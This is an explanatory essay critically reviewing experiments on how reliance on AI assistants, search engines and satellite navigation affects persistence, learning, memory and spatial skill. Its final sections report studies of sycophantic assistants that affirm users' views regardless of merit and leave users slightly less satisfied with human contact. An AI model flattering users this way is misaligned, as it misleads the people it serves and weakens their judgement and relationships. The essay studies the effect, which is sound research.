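Dorota now asks the assistant what to offer when a customer disputes a bill. If the service goes down, she will have to work out an offer herself, and she may have less patience for that than she used to. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) propose that this happens to users in general because assistants condition people to expect immediate answers, which makes ordinary effort feel like too much.

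The experiments are fairly good evidence that people do slightly worse just after losing access to an AI assistant. The evidence that they give up sooner is weaker, and most of the longer studies did not measure persistence.

### Fifteen fractions

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 3/5 + 1/4. About half had an assistant in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. It already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. For the last three problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning. The control group did all 15 alone. Anyone could skip a problem, and nobody earned more for right answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that a person had stopped trying.

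On the last three problems, people who had lost the assistant solved 57% and skipped 20%. The control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Much of that gap may come from whom the researchers excluded. To leave out people who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. Along with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 with the assistant. As a result, the comparison left out the weakest members of the control group but included most of the weakest people with the assistant.

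If we count everyone the researchers dropped as solving none of the last three problems, the control group's score falls to about 54% and the assistant group's to about 55%, so the gap disappears. This assumption is extreme, but someone who can't solve even three of 12 fraction problems probably wouldn't have solved many of the last three.

The researchers fixed this problem in the second experiment, with 667 people. Everyone started with three easy fraction problems and no help, and the researchers dropped those who solved none of them. Exclusions were now nearly equal, at 12% of the assistant group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar, with worked examples they had already seen, so both groups lost their sidebars before the last three problems.

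The gap in problems solved shrank to six points, with 71% for people who had lost the assistant and 77% for the control group, which is still unlikely to be chance. The first group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group skipped 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. So the better experiment supports a small drop in performance but doesn't establish that people gave up sooner.

Even the six points may not all be due to the assistant. The instructions encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, and the other group to use the AI. When the assistant was removed, some people in the AI group may have had no paper in front of them.

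### The people who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants how they had used the assistant. The table gives the participants' results on the last three problems, when nobody had help.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
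| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so we can't conclude from these results that copying answers does harm and asking for hints does not. People who ignored the assistant (third row) had done the same work as the control group, without AI, yet their solve rate was 12 points higher. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. A similar difference could also explain why the solve rate of people who asked for answers was 12 points below the control group's.

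Liu and colleagues accept that this comparison isn't necessarily causal. A causal reading has some support, since the groups did about equally well on the three easy fractions at the start, and only the answer-seekers later fell below their own starting score. However, scores on three easy fractions are weak evidence of who will persist with a hard one. Someone who wanted to finish quickly might solve the easy problems, copy the answers to the next 11 and skip the last few. To establish cause, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to get answers or hints.

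*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, has a similar limitation. People who had asked an AI for help later solved 3.42 items per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. The researchers randomly varied how much it cost to ask, but participants chose whether to ask, so this comparison isn't randomized.

### Reading without help

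The third experiment by Liu and colleagues is their best evidence on persistence. They gave 201 people reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test. People who had used the assistant for five questions solved 76% of the next three without it, while the control group solved 89%. They skipped 8%, compared with 1% in the control group. Both differences remained when the researchers dropped the two lowest scorers from the assistant group to make the groups equal in size.

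Those percentages are based on few skipped questions. After exclusions, 85 people had used the assistant, so 8% is about 20 skipped questions out of 255. The researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time. That is reasonable, but the participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had little reason to read two paragraphs about bus lanes.

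### Lost patience or lost practice?

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways an assistant could make people less persistent. First, it could change how long people think a task should take. If an assistant does everything in seconds, ten minutes of unaided work feels slow, so they ask for help again and the feeling grows. Second, people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do, so they could give up on problems they would have been able to solve.

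Both are plausible, but the experiments measured neither. The researchers didn't ask participants how long they expected a problem to take or how capable they felt. They also tested people immediately, so they can't tell whether the effect lasts until the next morning or builds up with daily use.

Lost practice could explain much of the fractions result without any change in expectations. By the time of the test, the control group had worked through 11 or 12 fractions by themselves. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to an earlier one. People in the control group had either solved it or seen the right answer after a mistake, while many of the others had probably copied the answer. Practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading result, because five short passages won't make anyone a much better reader. But people may also have been annoyed at losing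 a tool without warning.

People who use AI assistants might give up sooner on their own because they have had less practice, or because they have learned to expect immediate answers. An experiment could separate these explanations by making some people wait a minute for each answer. They would miss as much practice as people who got answers at once, but they wouldn't learn to expect immediate answers.

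Some evidence from outside the laboratory favours the explanation that people lose practice. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving things on the screen. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% when they were studying, but didn't fall in supervised placement tests.

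But students in supervised tests got fewer word problems right. On questions the platform picked at random, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a student with a 70% chance of being right, that would mean a drop to about 64%.

In supervised tests, these students took as long as before but got fewer problems right, as one would expect if they had practised less. If they had lost patience with hard problems, they would probably have hurried. This is only weak evidence, because a placement test decides which courses students can take, which gives them a strong reason to keep trying. The records also don't show who used a chatbot, and the true figure behind the 25% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

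### Asking sooner

A person can also give up sooner while help is still available, by asking for it earlier. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani measured this directly in a three-month experiment with chess students, described in Knowledge at Wharton. They randomly divided more than 200 students into two groups. Both groups received automatic tips at important moments in their games, but one could also ask for help at any time, including the best next move.

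At first, the students who could ask for the best move rarely did. By the end they were asking every three or four moves, even though some told the researchers that this wouldn't help them beat people later. Their play improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the students who got only the automatic tips, and a difference remained weeks later.

This experiment is much stronger evidence than a 15-minute one that reliance on instant help can grow. But it doesn't separate the effect on patience from the effect of less practice, because a student who asks for every third or fourth move has chosen far fewer moves alone. It also compared two ways of giving help, without a group that had no AI. Students with the button still improved, but the experiment can't show whether they would have done better with no help at all.

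### Four weeks of news stories

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) recruited 67 people online from the US and UK and asked them to judge whether news headlines, each shown with a picture, were real or fake. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, people judged four headlines alone, discussed the same four with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new ones alone.

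The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with it. On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy had fallen 15.3 points by week four, compared with the end of the first session, when people had already talked to the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* incorrectly describes this as a decline from before the study started.

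Accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting harm, because by then people had gone two weeks without the study's chatbot. It was 6.8 points lower in week four than in the first session, but that difference could be chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger drop at the end of a session was partly due to short-term dependence or tiredness, and that people recovered somewhat between sessions.

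The study had no group that judged news without a chatbot, so it can't show that the chatbot caused either drop. People may have been getting bored with the task. The decline came almost entirely from fake items. If people had only become more likely to call everything real, they would have got more of the real items right, and they didn't. But people who were bored and also called items real when unsure could have produced that pattern.

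The researchers also contrast coaching with answering, which MIT News presents as the difference between a coach and a crutch. A language model labelled what the chatbot had done in each conversation. People tended to be better at spotting fakes afterwards if the chatbot had asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29). When it gave answers away at the start, people tended to have been less accurate before getting its help.

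The contrast would be worth testing in an experiment, but the researchers didn't control which conversations contained questions. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before the chatbot's help. Rani and colleagues take this as a sign of learning, but the chatbot may also have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. Questions about how confident people were correlated with worse results afterwards (−0.42). The study compared 21 kinds of behaviour with several measures of accuracy, so a few correlations would look significant by chance.

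### Essays and brain activity

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays. For three sessions, one group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the rest used no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain are linked. They also struggled to quote essays they had finished minutes earlier. By the third session they were mostly copying and pasting, so their poor recall is unsurprising.

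Only the fourth session tested how people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it. Eighteen of the original participants came back. The ChatGPT users now wrote without tools, while the no-tools group switched to ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity than the no-tools group had in its later sessions, but stronger connectivity than that group had in its first. The first session is arguably the fairer comparison, since the former ChatGPT users were also writing without tools for the first time in the study. Human teachers and an AI judge both gave the former ChatGPT users' essays high scores.

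In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a study like the original needs about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also note that the original study's brain analysis involved up to 1,000 separate tests, and that its paper doesn't clearly explain how it corrected for false positives. The original paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. People in that session chose topics they had written about before, so familiarity could have affected both their brain activity and their essays.

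Their most useful objection is that weaker connectivity could come from a change of strategy or attention, and doesn't necessarily mean that someone is thinking less. The search-engine group also relied on an outside tool, but its members could quote their essays about as well as the group with no tools.

Kosmyna told WBUR (2025) that the results didn't mean the students had "brain rot or brain damage", and the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) website calls the conclusions preliminary. The study is reasonable evidence that people engage less with an essay while ChatGPT writes it, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they give up sooner on the next one.

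### When help improves later work

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students allowed to use AI while learning a topic did better than other students when tested later without it. The researchers gave 211 US college students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it, and randomly chose who could use AI. On a test afterward without help, the students allowed AI scored 6.7 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, again without help, they were still 5.1 points ahead, and their new essays were clearer and more relevant to the question.

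Students in the AI group were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain about a third of the immediate gain. But cheating on the first test wouldn't have helped anyone answer different questions a week later.

The experiment differed from the fractions experiments in several ways:

| | Liu and colleagues, fractions | Contractor and Reyes |
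|---|---|---|
| Task | Practising a familiar skill | Learning unfamiliar material |
| Most common use of AI | Getting answers | Explaining concepts |
| Reward for right answers | None | Lottery tickets |
| Test without AI | Immediate, with no warning that the assistant would go | Immediate, then again a week later |
| Result without AI | Slightly worse | Better |

Two experiments can't show which difference mattered, but time spent learning is a good candidate. Students with AI worked for as long as the others, about 33 minutes, but spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes warn that people outside a laboratory may use AI to finish early instead. Dolan (2026) describes another experiment in which, weeks later, students who had studied with ChatGPT remembered less, even though such tools can make the initial learning faster.

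How students chose to use the AI also seemed to matter. Those who used it mainly for explanations kept about two-thirds of their advantage on the test a week later, and their later essays were somewhat better, although the estimates are imprecise. Those who had it write for them produced much better essays that day, but no better ones a week later. As with the fractions, the students chose their own approach, so other differences between the groups could explain the results.

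Contractor and Reyes also pooled 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments. On average, AI raised learning by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Losses often came from experiments in which AI could do the practice for the learner. In one, by Bastani and co-authors, school students with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam. A version that gave hints largely avoided this loss. Many of the experiments tested specially designed tutors, so the average is a poor estimate of an ordinary assistant's effect on learning.

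*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and co-authors in which AI improved people's work while they had access to it, with no detectable loss or benefit afterwards.

Experts have improved by studying with AI. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compared professional players of the board game Go with others who had no access to AI for at least six months because of military service. Once open-source Go programs became available, the players with access moved closer to the AI's standard of play than those without. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four chess grandmasters studied selected examples of play by the program AlphaZero. All four then solved more puzzles, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points, but the study had no comparison group, so it could not rule out that they improved through practice alone.

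These players used AI to prepare for games and puzzles they would face alone, so they had a reason to understand a move as well as copy it. Yet even in chess, the effect of AI feedback depends on when people ask for it. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 players on an online platform. AI feedback on failures improved the players' later performance, while feedback on successes made it worse. They were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success.

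## What do search engines and satellite navigation show about long reliance?

The chess experiment ran for three months, but most experiments on AI help are over within an hour. People have had search engines and satellite navigation for about two decades, long enough for slow effects to appear. Like an AI assistant, both tools are nearly always at hand, and they are usually right and quicker than working something out alone.

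People have used search engines and satellite navigation for two decades, but evidence about the effects of long-term use is limited. Researchers can randomly decide who uses one of these tools for an afternoon, but they have rarely done so for months. Studies of long-term use mostly compare people who chose how much to use the tool, so it is hard to separate the tool's effects from existing differences between those people.

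### Remembering where to look

Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) reported in *Google Effects on Memory* that when people expected to have access to information later, they remembered less of the information itself and more about where to find it.

This needn't be a loss. Dorota doesn't need to memorise a completion date if she knows which folder holds the signed contract. But if she does remember it, she will notice at once when the assistant's summary gives a different date. Otherwise, she will catch the mistake only if she already has a reason to open the folder.

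The study is often cited as evidence about the internet, but The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that it didn't involve the internet. Participants typed trivia into a computer and might have forgotten just as much after writing it in a notebook or telling a friend.

Sparrow and colleagues also reported that difficult questions make people think of computers. They used a version of the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of a word and try to ignore its meaning. People tend to be slower when the word is already on their mind, and participants were slower on words to do with computers after hard questions. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate this result in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*. A separate attempt two years later reached the conclusion in its title, *No conclusive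 evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*.

These failures don't refute the memory experiments, which tested something else, but they are a reason to expect a smaller effect than the original paper reported. Camerer and colleagues estimated that even the genuine effects in their project were about 71% as large as first published.

In *Google effects on memory*, Gong and Yang (2024) pooled later studies of people relying on the internet instead of remembering things. The effect was weaker in people who already knew more, and stronger on phones than on computers. It was also stronger in people who had used the internet before, as we would expect if reliance grows with use. But experienced internet users also differ in many other ways, and a meta-analysis can't adjust for those differences if the original studies didn't.

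### One search leads to another

Starting with a search makes people more likely to search again. Benjamin Storm and colleagues told one group to answer a set of questions from memory and another to look the answers up online. Both groups then got easier questions and could choose whether to use Google. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are to keep Googling* (2016), people who had started with the internet used it more for the easier questions than the memory group did. They did so even when searching meant getting up from a sofa to use an old, slow iPod.

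The publisher's announcement, Cision's *How the Internet is increasingly taking over human memory*, reports that 30% of the people who had started with the internet didn't try to answer even one easy question from memory. They also turned to the internet sooner.

The researchers decided who searched first, so a prior liking for Google can't explain the difference. But the experiment can't support Storm's conclusion that "memory is changing", because it measured only what people did shortly after being told to search, much like the later experiment on carryover with chatbots. Most of the effect probably wears off between one occasion and the next. If each search permanently made the next one more likely, twenty years of searching should have left people hardly using their memories. Nobody knows how much of the effect remains.

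Searching also seems to make people feel more knowledgeable. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) found across nine experiments that people who had looked up explanations online then rated themselves as better able to answer questions on unrelated subjects, even when their searches had found nothing. One possible reason, suggested in *One with the Cloud* (Ward, 2013), is that people lose track of where their own memory ends and the internet begins.

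Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the effect in four further experiments, reported in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching, so the inflated confidence can't come only from what they read. People who overrate their knowledge don't necessarily know less, but they have one less reason to check it.

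### The top of the list

A search engine puts the results it rates best at the top, and people learn to start there. In *In Google we trust*, Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007) tested how far people trust this ranking. They gave college students ten search tasks and tracked their eyes as they looked at Google's results. Some students saw the results in the usual order. Others saw the top two results swapped, or the whole page reversed so that Google's tenth choice came first.

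Students strongly favoured links near the top of the search results, even when their descriptions were less relevant. They looked harder when the results were worse, but not enough to make up for the bad order.

Nine years later, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski (2018), in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany. Students who saw the results in reverse order looked at the page for 37.6 seconds per task, compared with 16.5 seconds for those who saw the normal order. Position still influenced where students looked, but their clicks depended on relevance, and they chose good results even when these were low on the page.

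The later students seem to have trusted the ranking less than the original students did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if years of reliance always made people more deferential. However, the later students were split into three groups, so only about eight saw each version of the page. The two studies also differed in country and tasks as well as year, so they can't establish a trend in either direction.

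Some of the preference for top search results may also have little to do with trust. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank on web search* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007) found that people took longer and succeeded less often when the result they needed was low on the page. Someone who reads from the top and stops at the first plausible link will favour high positions whatever they think of Google.

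Schultheiß and colleagues note that search engines also use clicks to adjust the order of their results. They cite one estimate that the top result gets 31% of all clicks, and another study in which people judged the top results to be only slightly more relevant than results much further down. If a company treated every click as evidence that a page was relevant, it would partly be measuring the effect of its own ranking. Developers who train an assistant on users' approval face a similar problem when users approve answers they haven't checked.

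### Following a route without learning it

Satellite navigation, or GPS, should be a better test of what happens to a skill, because people once had to find their own way. Researchers can also measure how well people do this with the device switched off.

One of the best-known experiments is from 2008, when phone navigation was still new. Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had 66 people walk six short city routes with three turns each (Jarrett, 2008, *Don't ditch your paper maps just yet*). Twenty-two used a phone with GPS, 23 used a paper map, and 21 followed a researcher along each route once before trying it alone. The GPS users stopped more often and walked further than the map users. Afterwards, they drew worse maps of the routes than the people who had followed the researcher.

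The people who had already walked each route once had an advantage in that last comparison. The researchers also thought that the GPS users might have been unfamiliar with the technology, and the screen was sometimes too small to show both the walker and the destination. Neither is much of a problem now. They also suggested that an instruction that keeps updating encourages people to look at the screen instead of the street, and this explanation still applies.

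How much a navigation tool leaves for the user to do may matter more than whether it is electronic. *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools* compared tools that required different amounts of planning. People who were shown the route simply followed it, and they were worse at recognising scenes they had passed than people with a paper map that showed no route.

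*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough review, covers 23 studies and combines the data from 18 of them. People who used GPS more, or who used it during the study, tended to know less about the places they had travelled through (a correlation of −0.18) and to rate their sense of direction lower (−0.25). Both correlations are weak. At −0.18, GPS use accounts for about 3% of the differences in how much people know about their surroundings.

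The review detected no overall link between GPS use and how well people find their way (0.07, with a margin of error from −0.28 to 0.41). But almost all of the experiments on this measured people while they were using GPS, and most found that it helped. Miola and colleagues point out that there is little evidence on how well people find their way once GPS is gone, which is what a withdrawal test would measure.

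### Fifty drivers in Montreal

One small study tested people without GPS and then followed some of them for years. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, recruited 50 regular drivers aged 19 to 35, estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use, and tested them in virtual mazes.

In one of these, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the distance. Participants saw the paths two at a time and had to learn which of each pair led to an object. They could learn where each object lay in relation to the landmarks, or they could learn a rule such as "go left when I see the pyramids", which is closer to obeying a satnav. The researchers then left the objects where they were but paired the paths differently. People who had learned the layout could still find the objects,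 while people who followed the old rule went the wrong way.

Drivers who had spent more hours using GPS did somewhat worse on their first attempt at the new pairs (a correlation of −0.22). In another maze, they noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and drew less accurate maps (−0.22).

About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back. Those who had used GPS most in between had declined most in map drawing (correlation −0.52) and on the second attempt at the new pairs (−0.68). These correlations are large but imprecise with only 13 people, and the margin of error for the second runs from −0.91 to −0.10. The follow-up found no link for the first attempt (0.05), where the original study had found one. Across both mazes and two measures of GPS use, only seven of 22 comparisons were statistically significant. All seven linked greater GPS use to worse results, which is more than chance alone would usually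 produce, though many of the measures overlap.

Dahmani and Bohbot hadn't planned the follow-up, and many participants had left the city or couldn't be reached. They caution against strong conclusions but say the link is likely to be causal.

### Do poor navigators use the device more?

Heavy GPS users may navigate worse because people who get lost easily use GPS more. Suppose that GPS does no harm, and that 100 good navigators score 80 on a map test and 100 poor ones score 60. If 30 of the good navigators and 70 of the poor ones use GPS heavily, the heavy users will average 66 and the light users 74. Anyone comparing the two groups could mistake the eight-point difference for a loss caused by GPS.

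Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule out the possibility that poor navigators turn to GPS to compensate. They asked people to rate their own sense of direction, which poor navigators should rate low, but the ratings were unrelated to lifetime GPS use (0.07).

The argument that heavy GPS users started out as able as everyone else depends on people knowing how well they navigate, and in this study they mostly didn't. Their self-ratings had no significant link with any score in one maze. In the other, people who rated themselves higher learned faster but then did worse on the new pairs. The ratings are even less help in the follow-up, where the margin of error for the link between GPS use and changes in self-rated sense of direction ran from −0.92 to 0.98, a range compatible with almost any relationship.

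The studies in Miola and colleagues' review also fit the idea that poor navigators use GPS more. In all five studies that compared people by how much they used GPS, which was mostly self-reported, heavier users knew less about their surroundings. Six experiments instead compared people who used GPS during the study with people who didn't. Two found that GPS users learned less, two found that they learned more on some measure, and two found no difference. We would expect weaker results from experiments if part of the link arose because poor navigators choose to use GPS more.

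The experimental results are also what we would expect if harm takes years to appear, since nearly all the experiments were brief. The two favourable results are less impressive than they sound, because one experiment let people use GPS during the test and the other found an advantage on only one of several measures. The closest thing to an experiment on lasting use had people wear GPS glasses for about three hours a week over three months and found no significant effect on their wayfinding, but Miola and colleagues rate its risk of bias as high. They think both causes may operate, with poor navigators relying on GPS more and losing practice as a result.

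Newer studies suggest that GPS use depends more on people's confidence and where they are going than on their skill. In *Spatial Cognition in the Field*, Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (2026) followed 217 people in Canada and Australia for two weeks and measured their time on Google Maps from phone data. It averaged about 13 minutes a day. People used it more when they travelled further and less in familiar places, but use had no significant link with their sense of direction or their ability to rotate shapes mentally. This is weak evidence against both explanations, since heavy users would be worse navigators if either were right. But two weeks of use is only a rough guide to lifetime use, and the study didn't test whether people could find their way unaided.

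*GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) found that older drivers who depended more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on navigation tests. The researchers suggest that confidence may determine who uses GPS, and that these drivers may have learned to find their way before GPS was common and kept the skill.

Researchers could settle the question by recruiting people who have just moved to a city, randomly asking half of them to go without turn-by-turn directions for a year, and then testing everyone without a device. Until someone does, the evidence supports only the claim that people who follow a device's directions often learn less about that route and may also get worse at learning new ones. The same uncertainty applies to any survey that finds weaker skills among heavy users of AI.

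### How well does the comparison hold?

AI assistants differ from both of the older tools in ways that could make long reliance better or worse for their users.

| | Search engine | Satellite navigation | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | A list of sources | The next turn | An answer in sentences |
| What is left to the user | Choosing a source and reading it | Choosing the destination | Sometimes only accepting or rejecting the answer |
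| Range | Almost any subject | One skill | Almost any subject, and many skills |
| Reasons | In the source, if it gives any | Usually none | Often included, or available on request |
| Fit to the user | Some | Little | Considerable, especially with memory |

The carryover from one use to the next applies best to AI assistants, because experiments have also found it with chatbots. The finding about memory is harder to apply. Someone who remembers where they read something can go back to the same page and judge who wrote it. After asking an assistant, they may remember only that they can ask again, and the next answer may be different.

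It is unclear whether an assistant would inflate people's sense of what they know more than a search engine does. An assistant answers in sentences that users could repeat to a colleague, so they may more easily mistake the answer for their own understanding. But Eliseev and Marsh's participants felt less knowledgeable when they read an explanation than when they had searched for it, and asking an assistant takes less searching. Shaw and Nave did find that access to an AI raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy, though on reasoning puzzles rather than explanations.

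The students in Germany could recover from a bad ranking because better results were further down the page. When an assistant gives a single answer, users see no other results. They can ask for alternatives or sources, but first they have to suspect that they need them.

Unlike a satnav, an assistant can explain its answers. "Turn left" teaches a driver very little about the city, whereas an explanation of why one settlement is fairer than another could help Dorota with the next dispute. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students who learned more with AI mostly used it for explanations. The map experiments likewise suggest that users need to do some of the planning themselves to learn. If Dorota reads only the figure at the end, she may learn as little as a driver following a satnav.

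Any loss of skill is harder to find with an assistant because it helps with so many tasks. After two decades, researchers still disagree about how GPS affects one skill that they can test in a maze. An assistant may help the same person with letters, sums, arguments and decisions, and that person could practice some of these less and others more. Age may matter too. Dorota learned to settle disputes before she had an assistant, and like the older drivers, she may keep the skill. Her successor may start the job with an assistant and never learn to settle disputes alone, and studies of people like Dorota wouldn't reveal that.

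A satnav also gives much the same directions to every driver who enters the same address, whatever the driver believes about the route, while an assistant's answer can depend on how the user words the question and what the user already seems to think. If Dorota writes that a customer is being unreasonable and asks what to offer, the assistant may base its advice on her view of the dispute.

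## Does an agreeable assistant change what people expect from other people?

When Dorota tells the assistant that a customer is being unreasonable, it may agree with her, whereas the firm's owner, who knows the customer, might not. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for an assistant's tendency to affirm a user's views whether or not this is warranted. If Dorota gets used to quick agreement, she could start to find a colleague who asks awkward questions tiring.

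Some experimental evidence suggests that it does, but the effects are small. After three weeks, people who used an affirming assistant were slightly less satisfied with their contact with others than people who used a neutral one, though they spent just as much time with others. In another experiment, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks felt a little less lonely, even though most had used them mainly to get things done. Studies lasting more than a few weeks are not experiments, so they can't show cause and effect.

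### After one conversation

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, report five studies with 3,075 US adults. In most of them, people discussed a personal problem with a version of GPT-4o. One version had instructions to agree with users and support their views. Another offered several perspectives without taking sides.

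In the first study, 228 people said what kind of support they wanted. They wanted sympathy and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but they wanted practical advice about equally from both. In the second study, 391 people rated the assistant they had talked with. The affirming assistant scored higher than the neutral one for sympathy and recognition, but not for practical advice. It therefore gave the kind of support that people mainly want from friends and family.

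In the third study, 592 people talked with one of the two assistants and then predicted how a conversation about the same problem would go with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the affirming assistant expected that making themselves understood would take more effort (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

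Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. A *d* of 0.18 is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had used the affirming assistant would expect more effort than the other about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the choice of assistant made no difference.

Participants only predicted how the conversation would go, so the study can't show whether they later avoided it or found it harder. Feeling that a problem needs no more discussion isn't necessarily bad, and a friend may prefer not to discuss it again.

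An earlier study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair a conflict. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. But in an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that, compared with a conversation with the neutral assistant, one conversation with the affirming assistant didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Both findings could be right, since someone can accept part of the blame and still not want to apologise.

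### Three weeks of agreement

In the fourth study, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 participants to the affirming assistant, the neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it. The table compares the affirming assistant with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Difference with the affirming assistant (d) | Unlikely to be chance? |
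|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | 0.19 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |

Average satisfaction was 5.51 on a seven-point scale with the affirming assistant and 5.70 with the neutral one. We would see the same difference if about one person in five had answered one point lower and everyone else the same. The gap between seeking advice from close friends and family and seeking it from the AI was 0.37 points narrower.

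The researchers had named four main outcomes in advance, and only the preference about advice changed. They had planned satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, so that result needs replication more than the first. The satisfaction figures come from weekly surveys, but the group without an assistant answered only the first and last surveys. The difference could therefore mean that the affirming assistant lowered people's satisfaction, that the neutral one raised it, or both.

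The conversations may also have made the effects larger than they would be in ordinary use. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. An assistant that always agrees is more likely to do harm in those conversations than when someone asks how to word a birthday message. On the other hand, the study lasted only three weeks. The shift in where people wanted to get advice appeared early and lasted throughout, which gives little indication of whether it would grow over a year.

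### Does the assistant make friends look worse?

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that satisfaction was lower because friends may seem less satisfying to people who feel almost as well understood by an AI. People with the neutral assistant felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the affirming assistant, the difference was only 0.13 points.

To examine this, the researchers used a *mediation analysis*, which divides an effect into a part that goes through a proposed cause and a part that doesn't:

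total effect = a × b + direct effect

The assistant lowered satisfaction by about 0.19 points in total. Of that drop, 0.079 points, or 41%, went through the lead that friends and family have over the AI. This part is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the assistant's effect on that lead and *b* is how strongly the lead is associated with satisfaction among people who had the same kind of assistant.

The experiment is good evidence about *a*, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. But they didn't control how large a lead each participant's friends had over the AI, so *b* is only a correlation. Suppose a participant falls out with her sister. She will probably feel less understood by the people in her life, which shrinks their lead, and she will also be less satisfied with her social life. That would happen whichever assistant she had, even if she never compared her sister to it.

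Once the researchers accounted for the lead, the direct effect was no longer statistically significant. They take this to suggest that people were less satisfied because the AI came so close to the humans in their lives. But the estimated direct effect was still about 0.11 points, more than half of the total, and the study was too small to tell whether there was a direct effect.

The explanation fits the data, but the analysis doesn't establish that the comparison with AI lowered anyone's satisfaction. A stronger test would change how understood people feel without changing how much the assistant agrees with them. For example, one assistant could restate the user's view accurately and then disagree with it.

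### First impressions wear off

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the affirming, neutral and challenging assistants, without knowing which was which. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the affirming assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

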